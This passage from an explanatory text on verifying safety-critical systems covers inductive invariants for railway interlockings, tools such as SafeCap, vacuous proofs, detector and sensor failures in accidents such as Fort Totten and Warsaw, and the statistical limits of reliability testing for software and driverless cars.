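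The property is true. From the idle state, the points can begin to move, or a route can lock them. Once they are locked, a train can enter, and the lock can't release until the train leaves. The system can therefore reach only four of its eight states: idle, moving, locked, and locked with a train.

The inductive proof still fails. In the state *O* = 1, *L* = 0, *M* = 0, a train is standing on unlocked points. The property holds because the points aren't moving, but *L* = 0 lets them start to move, so *M* and *O* can both be 1 in the next state. The tool reports a violation, which is a false positive because a train can't get onto unlocked points.

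The proof is missing the fact that *O* implies *L*, meaning that the points are locked whenever a train is on them. Engineers call such a helper property a *lemma* or a *strengthening invariant*. The tool now proves the two properties together by going through the six possible events.

| Event | Why *M* and *O* are not both 1 afterwards | Why *O* still implies *L* |
|---|---|---|
| Points start to move | *L* = 0, so by the lemma *O* = 0 | *O* and *L* don't change |
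| Points stop | *M* = 0 | *O* and *L* don't change |
| Train enters | *M* = 0 | *L* = 1 |
| Train leaves | *O* = 0 | *O* = 0 |
| Route locks the points | *M* and *O* don't change | *L* = 1 |
| Lock releases | *M* and *O* don't change | *O* = 0 |

The lemma is needed in the top row, the step that failed before. The tool also proves the lemma, so a wrong one does no harm. Suppose a train could enter at the same instant the lock released. Both rules would allow this, and the tool would correctly reject the lemma because the train would end up on unlocked points, which could then move under it.

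The table never uses the rule that a route locks the points only if *M* = 0. That rule would matter if a designer dropped the check on *M* from the rule for trains and relied on the lock alone. The points would still be safe, but the proof would need a second lemma, that *L* and *M* are never both 1. Designers of real interlockings leave out many checks in this way, so proofs about them need many lemmas.

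### Longer histories

With *k*-induction, the tool can sometimes prove the property without a lemma. It requires *k* good states in a row before the violation, which rules out starting states that could not follow from earlier good ones. In the example, the state with a train on unlocked, stationary points can be entered only from a state in which the points were moving under the train. That earlier state is already a violation, so no other good state can lead to the one with stationary points.

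If a cycle can pass in which nothing happens, the system can stay in that impossible state for any number of cycles, so the false positive remains for every *k*. James and colleagues therefore use a version that forbids a history from visiting the same state twice. A history of two or three steps is then enough for the points.

They also compared the methods on a toy pedestrian crossing, where cars and pedestrians must never have a green light at the same time. Bounded checking found no violation up to any limit they tried, plain induction gave a false positive, and *k*-induction without repeats proved the property.

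On real railways, checking longer histories can take too much computing time. Vu, Haxthausen and Peleska (2014), in *Formal Modeling and Verification of Interlocking Systems Featuring Sequential Release*, verified a model of Denmark's new interlockings, including the movement of trains. Plain induction gave false positives, and raising *k* made run times grow so fast that they could not verify even small made-up networks.

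They went back to *k* = 1 and added lemmas. One lemma is that trains have no gaps, so if a train occupies a section of track but its head is further on, it must also occupy the next section. Without this lemma, the tool would consider trains with their middles missing, because the model stores the occupation of each section as a separate bit. With these lemmas, they proved for every network they tried that trains would not collide or derail.

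### SafeCap's count

SafeCap, the tool that Iliasov and colleagues built for British interlockings, uses induction throughout. It turns each signalling rule into an inductive invariant and splits the interlocking program into *state updates*. Each update is one way that a pass through part of the code can change the stored values. Every pair of an invariant and an update needs its own proof. The table for the points had two invariants and six events, so it needed 12 proofs.

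A typical British interlocking has around 50 invariants and 10,000 updates, which require about 500,000 proofs. Iliasov and colleagues compare this with roughly 2²⁰⁰⁰ potentially reachable states, a number with more than 600 digits. Doubling the program's length only roughly doubles the number of proofs.

SafeCap's reported run times for three projects were 3, 37 and 265 seconds on a 16-core computer. The slowest interlocking was not much larger on the map than the one that took 37 seconds (190 routes against 140). But it had 112,560 updates against 11,078, because its code was much more complex. SafeCap also needed up to 67 gigabytes of memory to process it.

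### False positives in practice

SafeCap fails on fewer than one in 10,000 provable conjectures. With 500,000 conjectures, even this low rate could mean up to about 50 false positives in one interlocking, which a signalling engineer has to look at.

SCADE, a commercial tool, did worse at the first attempt when James and colleagues used it to check 109 safety conditions on an industrial interlocking. It proved 54 and gave counterexamples for the other 55, all of them false positives. James and colleagues had to add about 100 invariants to remove these. The computer needed less than ten seconds to check all 109 conditions, so nearly all of the work was finding and justifying the invariants.

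Some of these additions are lemmas that the tool can prove, like "*O* implies *L*". Others are assumptions about equipment. James and colleagues give the example of a three-way switch with one input for each position. The switch can't be in two positions at once, so an engineer may tell the tool to ignore states where two of the inputs are on. But wet leaves could bridge two of the contacts and put the controller in a state that the proof left out. The tool can't check an assumption like this, so someone who knows the equipment must check it.

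A report about an unreachable state can also be useful. Iliasov and colleagues class some of theirs as *vulnerabilities*, where only logic elsewhere in the program currently prevents the violation. An engineer who later changes that logic without knowing what depends on it could make the violation possible.

The train manufacturer Siemens developed a verifier for its own interlockings with Swansea University. The verifier tries induction first and, if that fails, searches for a real counterexample up to 100 cycles from the start. Bryant (2023) writes in *Exploring the IC3 Algorithm to Improve the Siemens-Swansea Ladder Logic Verification Tool* that 30% to 40% of about 240 groups of safety properties end in an ambiguous failure. Such a failure may be a false positive or a real mistake in the program, so this figure is not a false-positive rate.

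Bryant's own tests left many checks undecided. One test program was an early version of a real interlocking in North Wales, from before Siemens had used the verifier on it. Of its 714 checks, induction proved 49.2%, the bounded search found counterexamples for 19.3%, and 31.5% remained undecided. Two artificial interlockings brought the total to 2,628 checks, of which 38.3% were undecided. Bryant raised the search limit to 300 cycles for a sample of 120 undecided checks, but this found no counterexamples and increased the average time per check from about two minutes to more than 17.

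The IC3 algorithm may close much of this gap because it searches for lemmas automatically. When it finds a good state that can step to a bad one, it tries to prove that the good state is unreachable. If it succeeds, it adds a condition that excludes that state and as many similar states as possible. For the set of points, it would start with the state in which the train is on unlocked points, and could arrive at "*O* implies *L*" without help.

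Bryant reports that two existing implementations of IC3 quickly settled the undecided checks and ran faster than the methods Siemens was using. An earlier implementation written at Swansea had worked on small programs but not on an industrial one, so implementation quality matters a good deal. Bryant's set-up didn't print the lemmas it found. Bryant suggests printing them as future work, which would let engineers confirm each result with plain induction.

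### How large a system the tools can handle

The largest Danish network that Vu and colleagues verified was the station at Køge, with 23 sets of points and 59 routes. Its model had 502 variables, and the proof took about 9.3 hours. A smaller stretch of the same line, with 179 variables, took half an hour. At that rate of growth, a very large station would be impractical to verify.

Later tools have gone much further. Bryant quotes a report that the Siemens verifier had by then checked about ten interlockings with up to 75,000 variables, taking about two hours for each, and had found mistakes that Siemens considers undetectable by testing. These results are not directly comparable with the Danish ones, because the Danish model included moving trains and its proof covered collisions and derailments, whereas the Siemens tool, like SafeCap, checks the control program against signalling rules.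 This is easier to prove but leaves more to be shown by other arguments.

Railways also keep the problem small by dividing it. Iliasov and colleagues say that two to four interlockings, each with its own program, typically control a project area such as a large British station. But some properties concern the boundary between two interlockings, and Bryant notes that a tool that checks only one interlocking is bound to fail on these properties. Engineers have to verify both interlockings together or make assumptions about how the neighbouring one will behave.

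The SPS had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. PLCverif checked SIF-X1 in under a minute, but Fernández and colleagues ran into state explosion in other protection functions, which had many more settings and inputs. For those functions, CERN had to rely on the laboratory tests that its access control experts were already running.

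## Whether a proved invariant means a safe system

When a program is proved to satisfy a property, its users have to trust the property instead of the code. Anyone who relied on SIF-X1 before CERN verified it had to trust about 700 lines of code, whereas now they have to trust 16 formulas and the proof's assumptions. This is usually an improvement, because an access-control expert can read a formula more easily than a program, but the formula can still be wrong. In *Driving Efficiency & Resilience to Human Error*, a presentation on SafeCap, Taylor (2019) describes formal verification as "comprehensive within the constraints of the properties being verified".

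A system can satisfy a proved invariant and still be dangerous. The invariant may leave out a condition that matters, be too weak, or be true only because the situation it describes never arises in the model. Its variables may not match the actual state of the rails, doors or wheels they represent. The compiler, the verification tool or another part of the trusted base may also be faulty.

### Missing conditions

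The toy invariant for the points allows the command to change only while the track is clear. But real points take a few seconds to move, so a train could arrive two seconds after the command changed, while they are still halfway across. The command doesn't change again while the train is there, so the invariant holds in every cycle even though the train derails. The invariant is missing a condition that the signal must stay red until the points have finished moving and are locked.

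Real interlockings need many such rules, and a tool checks only the ones on its list. *Automated formal verification of railway signalling interlockings* (Iliasov and Taylor, 2019) lists six signalling principles that SafeCap verified at the time. By 2022 it verified 55, so a 2019 check that found no violations covered much less than one in 2022.

CERN found a missing condition in SIF-2, the SPS function that controls the change between beam and access modes. The protection system's design document contains 106 formulas for 29 program modules. When Fernández and colleagues checked the formula for switching to beam mode, PLCverif returned a counterexample because the documented formula lacked a variable. A second check, on the conditions for releasing an access key, also failed. This time the variables were missing from the program, which the engineers corrected before the system went into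 service.

In both cases, the tool could show only that the program and the formula disagreed. People had to work out which was wrong, and for the access key they had to discuss it with the experts on the protection system. The disagreement also exposed the faults. If a programmer had copied the incomplete formula into the code, the proof would have succeeded.

The security of Wi-Fi had a similar gap for more than a decade. WPA2, the standard protection for Wi-Fi networks at the time, begins with a handshake of four messages in which a phone and an access point agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers had proved that the key stays secret and that each side can confirm the other's identity. Vanhoef and Piessens (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, then broke the protection without breaking either property:

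1. The attacker lets the first three messages through, and the phone installs the key.
2. The attacker blocks the phone's fourth message, so the access point sends the third one again.
3. The phone installs the same key a second time and resets its packet counter.
4. The phone encrypts new packets with combinations of key and counter that it has already used, which can let the attacker work out what they contain.

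The attacker never learns the key. The proofs did not model key installation, so they left out the requirement that a phone must not reinstall a key it is already using.

### Points free to move

On British railways, missing conditions have caused dangerous failures in service. The program for a Solid State Interlocking has a block for each set of points that defines when the points are free to move in each direction. Other parts of the program check this block before moving the points, so it works like a small specification inside the program. If the block omits a track section, every route that relies on it can move the points without checking that section.

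Minkowitz's *Rule-Directed Safety Validation of SSI-Based Interlocking Application Data Models* describes a verification tool made by the signalling supplier Alstom. According to Minkowitz, incorrect free-to-move conditions were the root cause of all the reported incidents that led Network Rail, which runs Britain's main lines, to require automatic checks. The tool has found three kinds of known error: commands sent without any free-to-move test, imprecise conditions, and tests that were incomplete where two interlockings meet.

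"All" must refer to a limited group of incidents, because a fault at Milton Keynes in December 2008 was of another kind. One day after new signalling came into use there, a driver waiting at a red signal saw it turn green while another train was still visible on the line ahead. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB, 2010) found that the data controlling the signal did not include whether the track ahead was occupied. The designer of a neighbouring interlocking had changed the messages that passed between the two interlockings, and the designer responsible for the signal had not fully understood the consequences. A checker and a tester missed the omission. RAIB also learned of data errors at Rugby, Glasgow Central, Peterborough and Shenfield that had not been detected before commissioning.

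A prover would have caught the Milton Keynes error if its rules required every section ahead of a green signal to be clear, and if it took the list of sections from the track plan rather than the faulty program. But Network Rail had asked for Alstom's tool mainly to check the conditions under which points are free to move, and a check limited to points would have passed this program. If engineers choose invariants from past incidents, the proofs will cover errors like those better than new ones.

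Alstom's tool is also slowest at the boundaries between interlockings. It checks all the points in an area of medium complexity within a few minutes, but a single set of points can take several days if trains can cross it in several ways between interlockings. Splitting the conditions into separate checks reduces that time considerably.

### Signalling principles instead of collisions

Iliasov and colleagues call a direct proof that trains never collide or derail "almost hopeless" in the strictest sense, although it would avoid the risk of an incomplete list of rules. Signals give drivers little information, and drivers can read them only from a short distance. Trains brake differently, and drivers sometimes misjudge this and pass a red signal. Some movements also break the rule that trains must stay apart, such as coupling two trains or letting them share a platform. Signalling can't fully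 protect these movements, so railways depend on staff and operating procedures. The Danish proof did cover collisions, but only for trains that behave as its model assumes.

SafeCap therefore checks the principles that signalling experts have derived from the basic aims. One requires an *overlap*, a stretch of track beyond a red signal where a train can stop safely if its driver brakes too late. Proof can show that an interlocking provides the overlap, but whether the overlap is long enough depends on how trains brake and drivers behave, which railways know from measurement and experience. Iliasov and colleagues base their confidence in the principles on expert review, risk assessment and two centuries of railway operation. The principles vary from region to region and change over time.

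By 2022 SafeCap's developers had verified 26 British interlockings, six as trials and 20 for live projects. They sort the reported violations into four classes:

| Class | What it means |
|---|---|
| Error | The program is wrong and needs correcting |
| Vulnerability | Other logic makes the violation impossible at present, but a later change could make it possible |
| Intentional violation | The railway deliberately breaks the rule at that place |
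| False positive | The tool reports a violation where none exists |

Intentional violations include letting a train shunt back and forth in a siding without involving the signaller, and letting one train couple to the front of another. These examples show that breaking an invariant doesn't always make a railway unsafe. Iliasov and colleagues give no totals for the four classes, so we can't tell from their results how often a reported violation was a real error.

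### Weak and empty properties

A small change of wording can weaken a rule. In his 2019 presentation, Taylor gives a SafeCap rule that when a point receives a new command, "no track sections over that point are occupied". The 2022 paper requires all those sections to be "proved clear". The two rules are equivalent while every detector works. If a detector stops reporting, however, a program might record its section as neither occupied nor clear. The points would then be allowed to move under the first wording but not under the second.

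The formula for SIF-X1 makes a similar choice by accepting a door as safe if it is closed or if a bypass variable for that door is set. A door can therefore be open even when the program has been proved to follow the formula. There may be good reasons for a bypass, but the proof doesn't show that the people allowed to set it will do so only when it is safe.

A property can also be *vacuously true*, meaning it holds only because the situation it describes never occurs in the model. Suppose two track sections, A and B, cover a set of points. To remove a false positive, one engineer adds the assumption that A and B are never occupied at the same time. Another engineer, thinking of longer trains, adds that any train on the points occupies both sections. Each assumption may have seemed reasonable on its own, but together they rule out every state with a train on the points.

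The prover reports "proved" for the claim that the points never move while a train is on them. It would report the same for the claim that they always move while a train is on them, because the model has no state in which a train is on the points.

This mistake is common. *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2001) reports that in hardware verification at IBM, typically about 20% of properties passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of its environment.

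### When the detector misses a train

A *track circuit* detects trains by sending an electrical signal through the rails. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal from the receiver, which reports the track as occupied whenever the signal disappears. The design is cautious because a broken wire also makes the track look occupied.

Suppose the track circuit at our points fails the other way and keeps reporting "clear" with a train present. The toy program then behaves like this:

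| Cycle | Train on the points? | Detector reading | Request | Command | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Clear | Left | Left | Holds |
| 2 | Yes | Clear | Left | Left | Holds |
| 3 | Yes | Clear | Right | Right | Holds |

In the third cycle, the points move under the train. The program has followed its rule, because the invariant refers to the detector reading, not the train. Adding the real train to the model would not help, because the proof would then need the assumption that the detector always registers it.

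On 22 June 2009, the same kind of failure killed nine people on the Washington Metro. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the accident in *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010). A train had stopped near Fort Totten station, but an unwanted oscillation in the track circuit equipment imitated the normal signal, so the control system did not detect the train. The speed command for the train behind it dropped to zero, then returned to 55 miles per hour 39 seconds later. The trains collided within another minute.

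The logic that sets the speed depends on the same kind of reading as the toy program. A proof that this logic never sends a train into a section reported as occupied would not have prevented this collision. The NTSB attributes the collision to the failure of the track circuit equipment and the transit authority's failure to use an improved test that would have revealed the equipment failure.

A detector can also be wrong about the position of the points. At Greenhill Upper Junction in Scotland, RAIB (2010) found that the signalling system had detected a group of points as set one way when one pair of ends lay the other way. The signal cleared, and on 22 March 2009 a train ran through the wrongly set points. The fault had been present since 18 January.

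A similar fault led to a derailment at Dalwhinnie, also in Scotland, in April 2021. RAIB's *Wrong side signalling failure and derailment at Dalwhinnie* (2022) traces the derailment to a wiring error made nine months earlier, when workers replaced the motor at one end of a crossover. Both ends should have been set the same way, but only one had moved. The wiring error still allowed the signal to clear, and an empty train took the wrong path. When the train forced the points apart at the far end, the system detected that they were wrongly set and automatically repeated the command to move them. According to RAIB's *Derailment at Dalwhinnie*, the points then moved under the train and derailed its rear three bogies, the frames that carry the wheels.

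SafeCap's proofs rely on the assumption that the wiring is correct. At Dalwhinnie, that assumption would have become false when workers replaced the motor, even though the program had not changed. A proof completed when the interlocking entered service would still have been valid for the model, but the model would no longer have matched the railway.

### The Warsaw landing

An aircraft that has just landed slows down with wheel brakes, *spoilers* and *thrust reversers*. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and reduce lift, and reversers redirect engine thrust forwards. Both can be disastrous if they open fully in flight, so an interlock blocks them until the aircraft is on the ground. The interlock can only detect a landing indirectly, from measurements of the landing gear.

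The Polish investigators' account, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), gives the conditions on the A320 at the time:

- The spoilers could extend if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, each under a load of at least 6,300 kilograms, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots.
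- The reversers could deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed.

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 approached Warsaw in heavy rain. Other aircraft had reported sudden changes in the wind, so the crew added about 20 knots to the approach speed. They also banked right to counter a crosswind. The right landing gear touched the 2,800-metre runway 770 metres from its start. The left gear did not register contact until nine seconds and 755 metres later.

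The crew had already selected full reverse thrust, but the interlock released the reversers and spoilers only when the left shock absorber compressed. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the end. One pilot and one passenger died. The investigators estimated that the aircraft needed about 310 more metres to stop.

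The investigators blamed the accident mainly on the crew, who continued the landing with too much speed and a tailwind well above the permitted limit, although they could still have gone around for another attempt. They added that the aircraft's design had limited the use of its brakes and that the crew could not override the interlock. They recommended that the manufacturer look into an emergency way to use the spoilers and reversers even when the normal conditions are not met.

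Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that the interlock malfunctioned. The property "the reversers deploy only if both shock absorbers are compressed" held throughout the landing, and a prover could have confirmed it for every state of the program. But the condition was a poor substitute for "the aircraft has landed" when the aircraft touched down on one side. The alternative condition, based on wheel speed, didn't help either, perhaps because the tyres were sliding on a layer of water. The investigators thought the sliding probably began at the start of the landing roll.

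The accident also shows that blocking an action isn't always safe. A railway interlock can usually leave the points where they are and keep the signals red. An aircraft on a short stretch of wet runway needs its brakes quickly, so its interlock must also make braking available within a stated time after touchdown. When sensor readings are unclear, this requirement conflicts with the requirement to prevent release in flight. Accepting one compressed shock absorber would have released the reversers sooner at Warsaw, but also made an unwanted release in flight easier. Engineers need flight data and judgement to set the limit.

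### Failures in the trusted base

Suppose the specification and the detector are both right, but a faulty compiler drops the test from "if track is clear then command := request". The controller will move the points whenever the signaller asks, even though the source program satisfies its invariant.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) looked for failures of this sort in three systems that let several computers share data or agree on a sequence of operations even when machines crash or messages go astray. Developers had formally verified important parts of all three, but testing and review uncovered 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. Some bugs crashed servers or gave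 clients wrong results.

No bugs were found in the proved protocols of the three research systems. This is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied, although three systems are a small sample. Most of the bugs were at the boundary between proved and unproved code, which suggests that testers should look there first.

The railway tools also have limits. Most British track plans exist only as images or drawing files that software can't readily interpret, so people have to prepare the plan for SafeCap by hand. If they leave out a track section, the invariants don't cover it. Alstom's tool relies on naming conventions to simplify some data about track sections, so a badly chosen name could make it simplify the wrong data.

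Iliasov and colleagues identify misreading of the interlocking program and faulty reporting of violations as two of the main hazards of their tool, SafeCap, since either could leave a serious error undetected. In 2022 SafeCap only supplemented the established manual checks and tests. Its developers were preparing a formal safety case in stages. Replacing either checking or testing would require stronger evidence, and replacing both would require stronger evidence still.

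### Checking the invariant

Advocates of proof can reply that most of these problems also affect testing. A tester needs some idea of correct behaviour too, and often keeps it in her head or spreads it over thousands of expected results. A written invariant can at least be reviewed. SafeCap's developers agree on a version in structured English before they write the formula, then trace the formula to clauses in the railway standards. Alstom has an independent validator choose the forbidden situations, so that the people who wrote the program don't also decide what counts as an error.

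An invariant can also be reused, so when engineers correct a SafeCap rule after one project, the correction applies to every later interlocking that follows the same principles. Similarly, *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) revisited the WPA2 handshake, added key installation to a much more detailed model, and proved that the repaired protocol resists the attack.

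Failed proofs are also useful in review. Fernández and colleagues say that some specifications at CERN were so complex that experts found it very hard to confirm that they described the desired behaviour. The experts found unwanted corner cases in the counterexamples and changed the specification where necessary. But a successful proof of a bad invariant produces no counterexample, so engineers have to test the invariant deliberately.

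A vacuity check changes part of the property and runs the proof again. The toy invariant is "the command equals the previous command, or the track is clear". If an engineer deletes the first half, the prover must show that the track is always clear. This proof should fail, since trains use the railway. If it succeeds, the model contains no trains on the points, as in the example with the two conflicting assumptions. The proof should also fail if the engineer deletes only the second half, because the points have to move sometimes. A simpler check is to have the tool find one reachable state with a train on the points.

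Engineers can also *mutate* the program, which means introducing small errors on purpose to see whether the invariant catches them. Four changes to the toy program give these results:

| Change to the program | Does the invariant still hold? |
|---|---|
| Remove the test for a clear track | No |
| Move the points only when the track is occupied | No |
| Always command left when the track is clear | Yes |
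| Never change the command | Yes |

The first two changes are dangerous, and both violate the invariant. The last two satisfy it because it doesn't require the points to follow the signaller's commands. An engineer has to decide whether it should. The omission may be only a nuisance on a railway, but a similar one in an aircraft's braking system could be fatal.

SafeCap passed a practical version of this test. According to Iliasov and Taylor, it found more than ten errors that people had planted in interlocking programs. It also found two previously known errors, in versions of the data that were not in service, that would have let points move under a train. These results show that the tool and its rules can catch such errors, but people can only plant errors they have thought of.

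Automated mutation has the same limit. If the program checks two track sections and the invariant mentions only one, deleting the check on the other section will reveal the gap, but if both omit the second section, there is no check to delete. An engineer could instead change the invariant to require that the neighbouring section also be clear, and see whether the proof fails. If it does, the counterexample would show points moving while a train stands next to them, and a signalling expert could judge whether that is dangerous. But somebody still has to think of the neighbouring section, or give the tool a track plan that shows it.

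In a test or simulation, engineers can watch for danger directly and record whether the invariant holds. If points move under a train while the invariant holds, the invariant is inadequate or one of its variables has the wrong value. A simulator may miss a wrong value because it usually sets the detector to "occupied" whenever it places a train on the track. A test on the real track can reveal the error, but no set of tests covers every situation, and engineers have to repeat the test as equipment ages or is replaced.

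The Washington Metro had a suitable field test before the Fort Totten collision. It had developed an improved check of its track circuits after two near-collisions in 2005 near Rosslyn station, where a circuit had failed to detect stopped trains. But none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about the improved procedure. Archived data showed that the Rosslyn circuit had the same problem as far back as 1988, the earliest year with available records.

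## How much a test campaign can show

A test that exposes a faulty track circuit is easy to interpret, but the value of a test that finds no fault depends on how long it ran.

### Failure-free hours

If a controller's failures are independent and occur at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, the probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*rT*). A controller that fails once in 1,000 hours on average has a 37% chance of running for 1,000 hours without failing, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence against that failure rate. The chance that it runs for 4,605 hours without failing is only 1%.

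To claim with confidence *C* that the rate is at most *r*, the tester chooses a run so long that a controller with exactly that rate would survive it with probability 1 − *C*:

```
e^(−rT) = 1 − C
T = −ln(1 − C) / r
```

For 99% confidence, −ln(0.01) is about 4.6, which gives these figures:

| Claim at 99% confidence | Failure-free evidence needed | Time on one unit |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10⁻⁴ failures per demand | 46,000 demands | depends on the length of a demand |
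| At most 10⁻⁷ failures per hour | 46 million hours | 5,250 years |
| At most 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 4.6 billion hours | 525,000 years |

One failure during the test raises the last requirement to 6.6 billion hours. Running 1,000 units in parallel would cut the 525,000 years to 525, provided the units receive different inputs, because copies of a program given the same inputs repeat the same result.

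The confidence figure means that a controller worse than the limit would pass such a test at most 1% of the time. It is easy to misread as a 99% chance that the tested controller meets the limit.

Relaxing the regulators' target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would be hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a single critical system has a probability of about 0.1 of failing at least once across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems.

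The formula also depends on four assumptions:

- Failures are independent and occur at a constant rate. A program with a fault fails whenever a certain input arrives, so the rate depends on how often the surroundings supply that input. If wet autumn leaves trigger the fault, a clean summer is poor evidence.
- Test conditions match service. A quiet branch line may never produce the sequence of trains that a busy junction produces every day.
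- The system stays the same. Hours on last year's program count for this year's only if the change did no harm.
- Somebody recognises every failure. If observers notice only one failure in ten, 4.6 billion apparently clean hours support a limit of 10⁻⁸, not 10⁻⁹.

### Debugging and redundancy

Butler and Finelli of NASA looked for ways to shorten the test in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example was a flight system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. One unit would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. Ten thousand units running at once would still take about 114 years, on average, to produce one failure, and a single failure gives a very rough estimate of the rate.

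Testing can still take impractically long with a *reliability growth model*, which predicts a program's final failure rate from the way earlier fixes reduced it. Testers run the program until it fails, fix the fault and carry on. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from six programs. In the first, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.00077 after six. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

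Testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones behind. Littlewood and Strigini report test data from a command and control system. By the 40th failure, total testing time was about 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was about 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

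Redundancy works well for hardware that wears out. Three programs written by separate teams could likewise vote on each output, and the system would fail only if at least two were wrong together. If each program fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. On that assumption, testers need to measure only each program's moderate failure rate.

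But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. Joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. The experiment revealed this because the programs failed fairly often. With better programs, joint failures might occur once in ten million hours, and a century of testing would probably reveal none. An engineer who then assumed independence could claim a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

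Butler and Finelli accept that this argument also limits the case for proof. No experiment can establish whether formal verification or redundant programs work better at these failure rates, so the choice must rest on extrapolation or other reasoning.

### How much prior belief helps

Before a test begins, engineers already know who wrote the program, how they wrote it and how similar programs have performed. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results. The method starts from a *prior*, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in.

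Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer who has almost no prior knowledge and so gives every failure rate equal weight. For this observer, a system that has run for *T* hours without failure has a probability of *T*/(*T* + *t*) of surviving another *t* hours, and so a 50:50 chance of surviving as long again. An observer who wants even odds of a further billion failure-free hours must therefore first see a billion.

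They then ask how strong a prior would have to be for a short test to suffice. Suppose the program must have a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. In one of their examples, the observer must put that chance at 45.8% before the test. The test raises it to 50%, so nearly all of the final confidence comes from the prior.

The prior also has to be supported by evidence, and a company's past record provides little. If a development method has succeeded on all *n* previous projects, and the observer had no earlier opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, this is about 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new product misses its target. Even this estimate assumes that the new project is like the old ones and that the old products met their targets.

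These arguments don't rule out statistical testing everywhere. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. An emergency shutdown system is a promising candidate for such testing because it acts only on demand. British nuclear guidance cited by Littlewood and Strigini in 1993 allowed no claim better than a 10⁻⁴ probability of failure per demand for safety-critical software. The formula requires 46,000 failure-free demands to support that figure, which an automated rig could plausibly run.

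In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question and denied having set any universal limit, since what testers can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. But they thought their basic message still held, and some requirements had become harder to meet. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail at most once in a billion demands, a target 100 times stricter than Sizewell B's two decades earlier.

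According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest safety level, but another part of the standard states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Crashes per mile

Road driving is easier to study statistically than flight control, because people already drive and often crash. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, this is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, or 270 times the rate that regulators set for catastrophic failures in aircraft. If driverless cars only had to match human drivers, they would have to demonstrate a much less demanding rate than aircraft do.

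Kalra and Paddock calculate the miles needed to show three things. Their example fleet has 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

| What the fleet must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures (95% confidence) | 275 million miles, 12.5 years | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that equals the human rate (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion miles, 400 years | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
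| A rate 20% better than the human rate (95% confidence, 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles, about 500 years | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The first row uses the formula from the start of this section, with miles in place of hours, and holds only if there are no deaths. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 578 million. Showing an improvement as small as 5% over human drivers' death rate would take 215 billion miles.

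Between 2009 and 2015, Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and were in 11 crashes, two with injuries and none fatal. Human drivers would average about one reported injury and 0.014 deaths over that distance. Kalra and Paddock cite a comparison suggesting that the cars might have fewer crashes with only property damage than human drivers, but it supported no conclusion about injuries or deaths. Trained operators sat behind the wheel and could take over, so developers had to work out afterwards what the car would have done alone.

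A larger fleet can show much more. At the human rates, 100 million miles of driving would produce on average about 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and one death. If a driverless fleet had only 40 reported injuries over that distance, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But zero deaths would be weak evidence of safety, because a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 34% chance of the same record. A company could therefore have good evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, without having good evidence that they kill fewer.

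Inferring fewer deaths from fewer injuries requires assuming that deaths fall when injuries do. Deaths may not fall if the software avoids common low-speed collisions but handles a rare high-speed situation badly.

The comparison group can also change the result. The national rate covers motorcycles, trucks and every kind of road and weather, so a taxi service that operates only on certain city streets needs a human rate for those streets. Many human crashes also go unreported. Kalra and Paddock estimate the true crash rate at 382 per 100 million miles, about twice the reported rate of 190. A company that records every minor collision would look worse than it should when compared with the reported rate. The human rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

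### Updates and untested situations

A fleet that needs 12.5 years to collect its evidence won't run the same software that whole time. If a company drives 100 million miles with ten successive versions, the current version may have driven only ten million of them.

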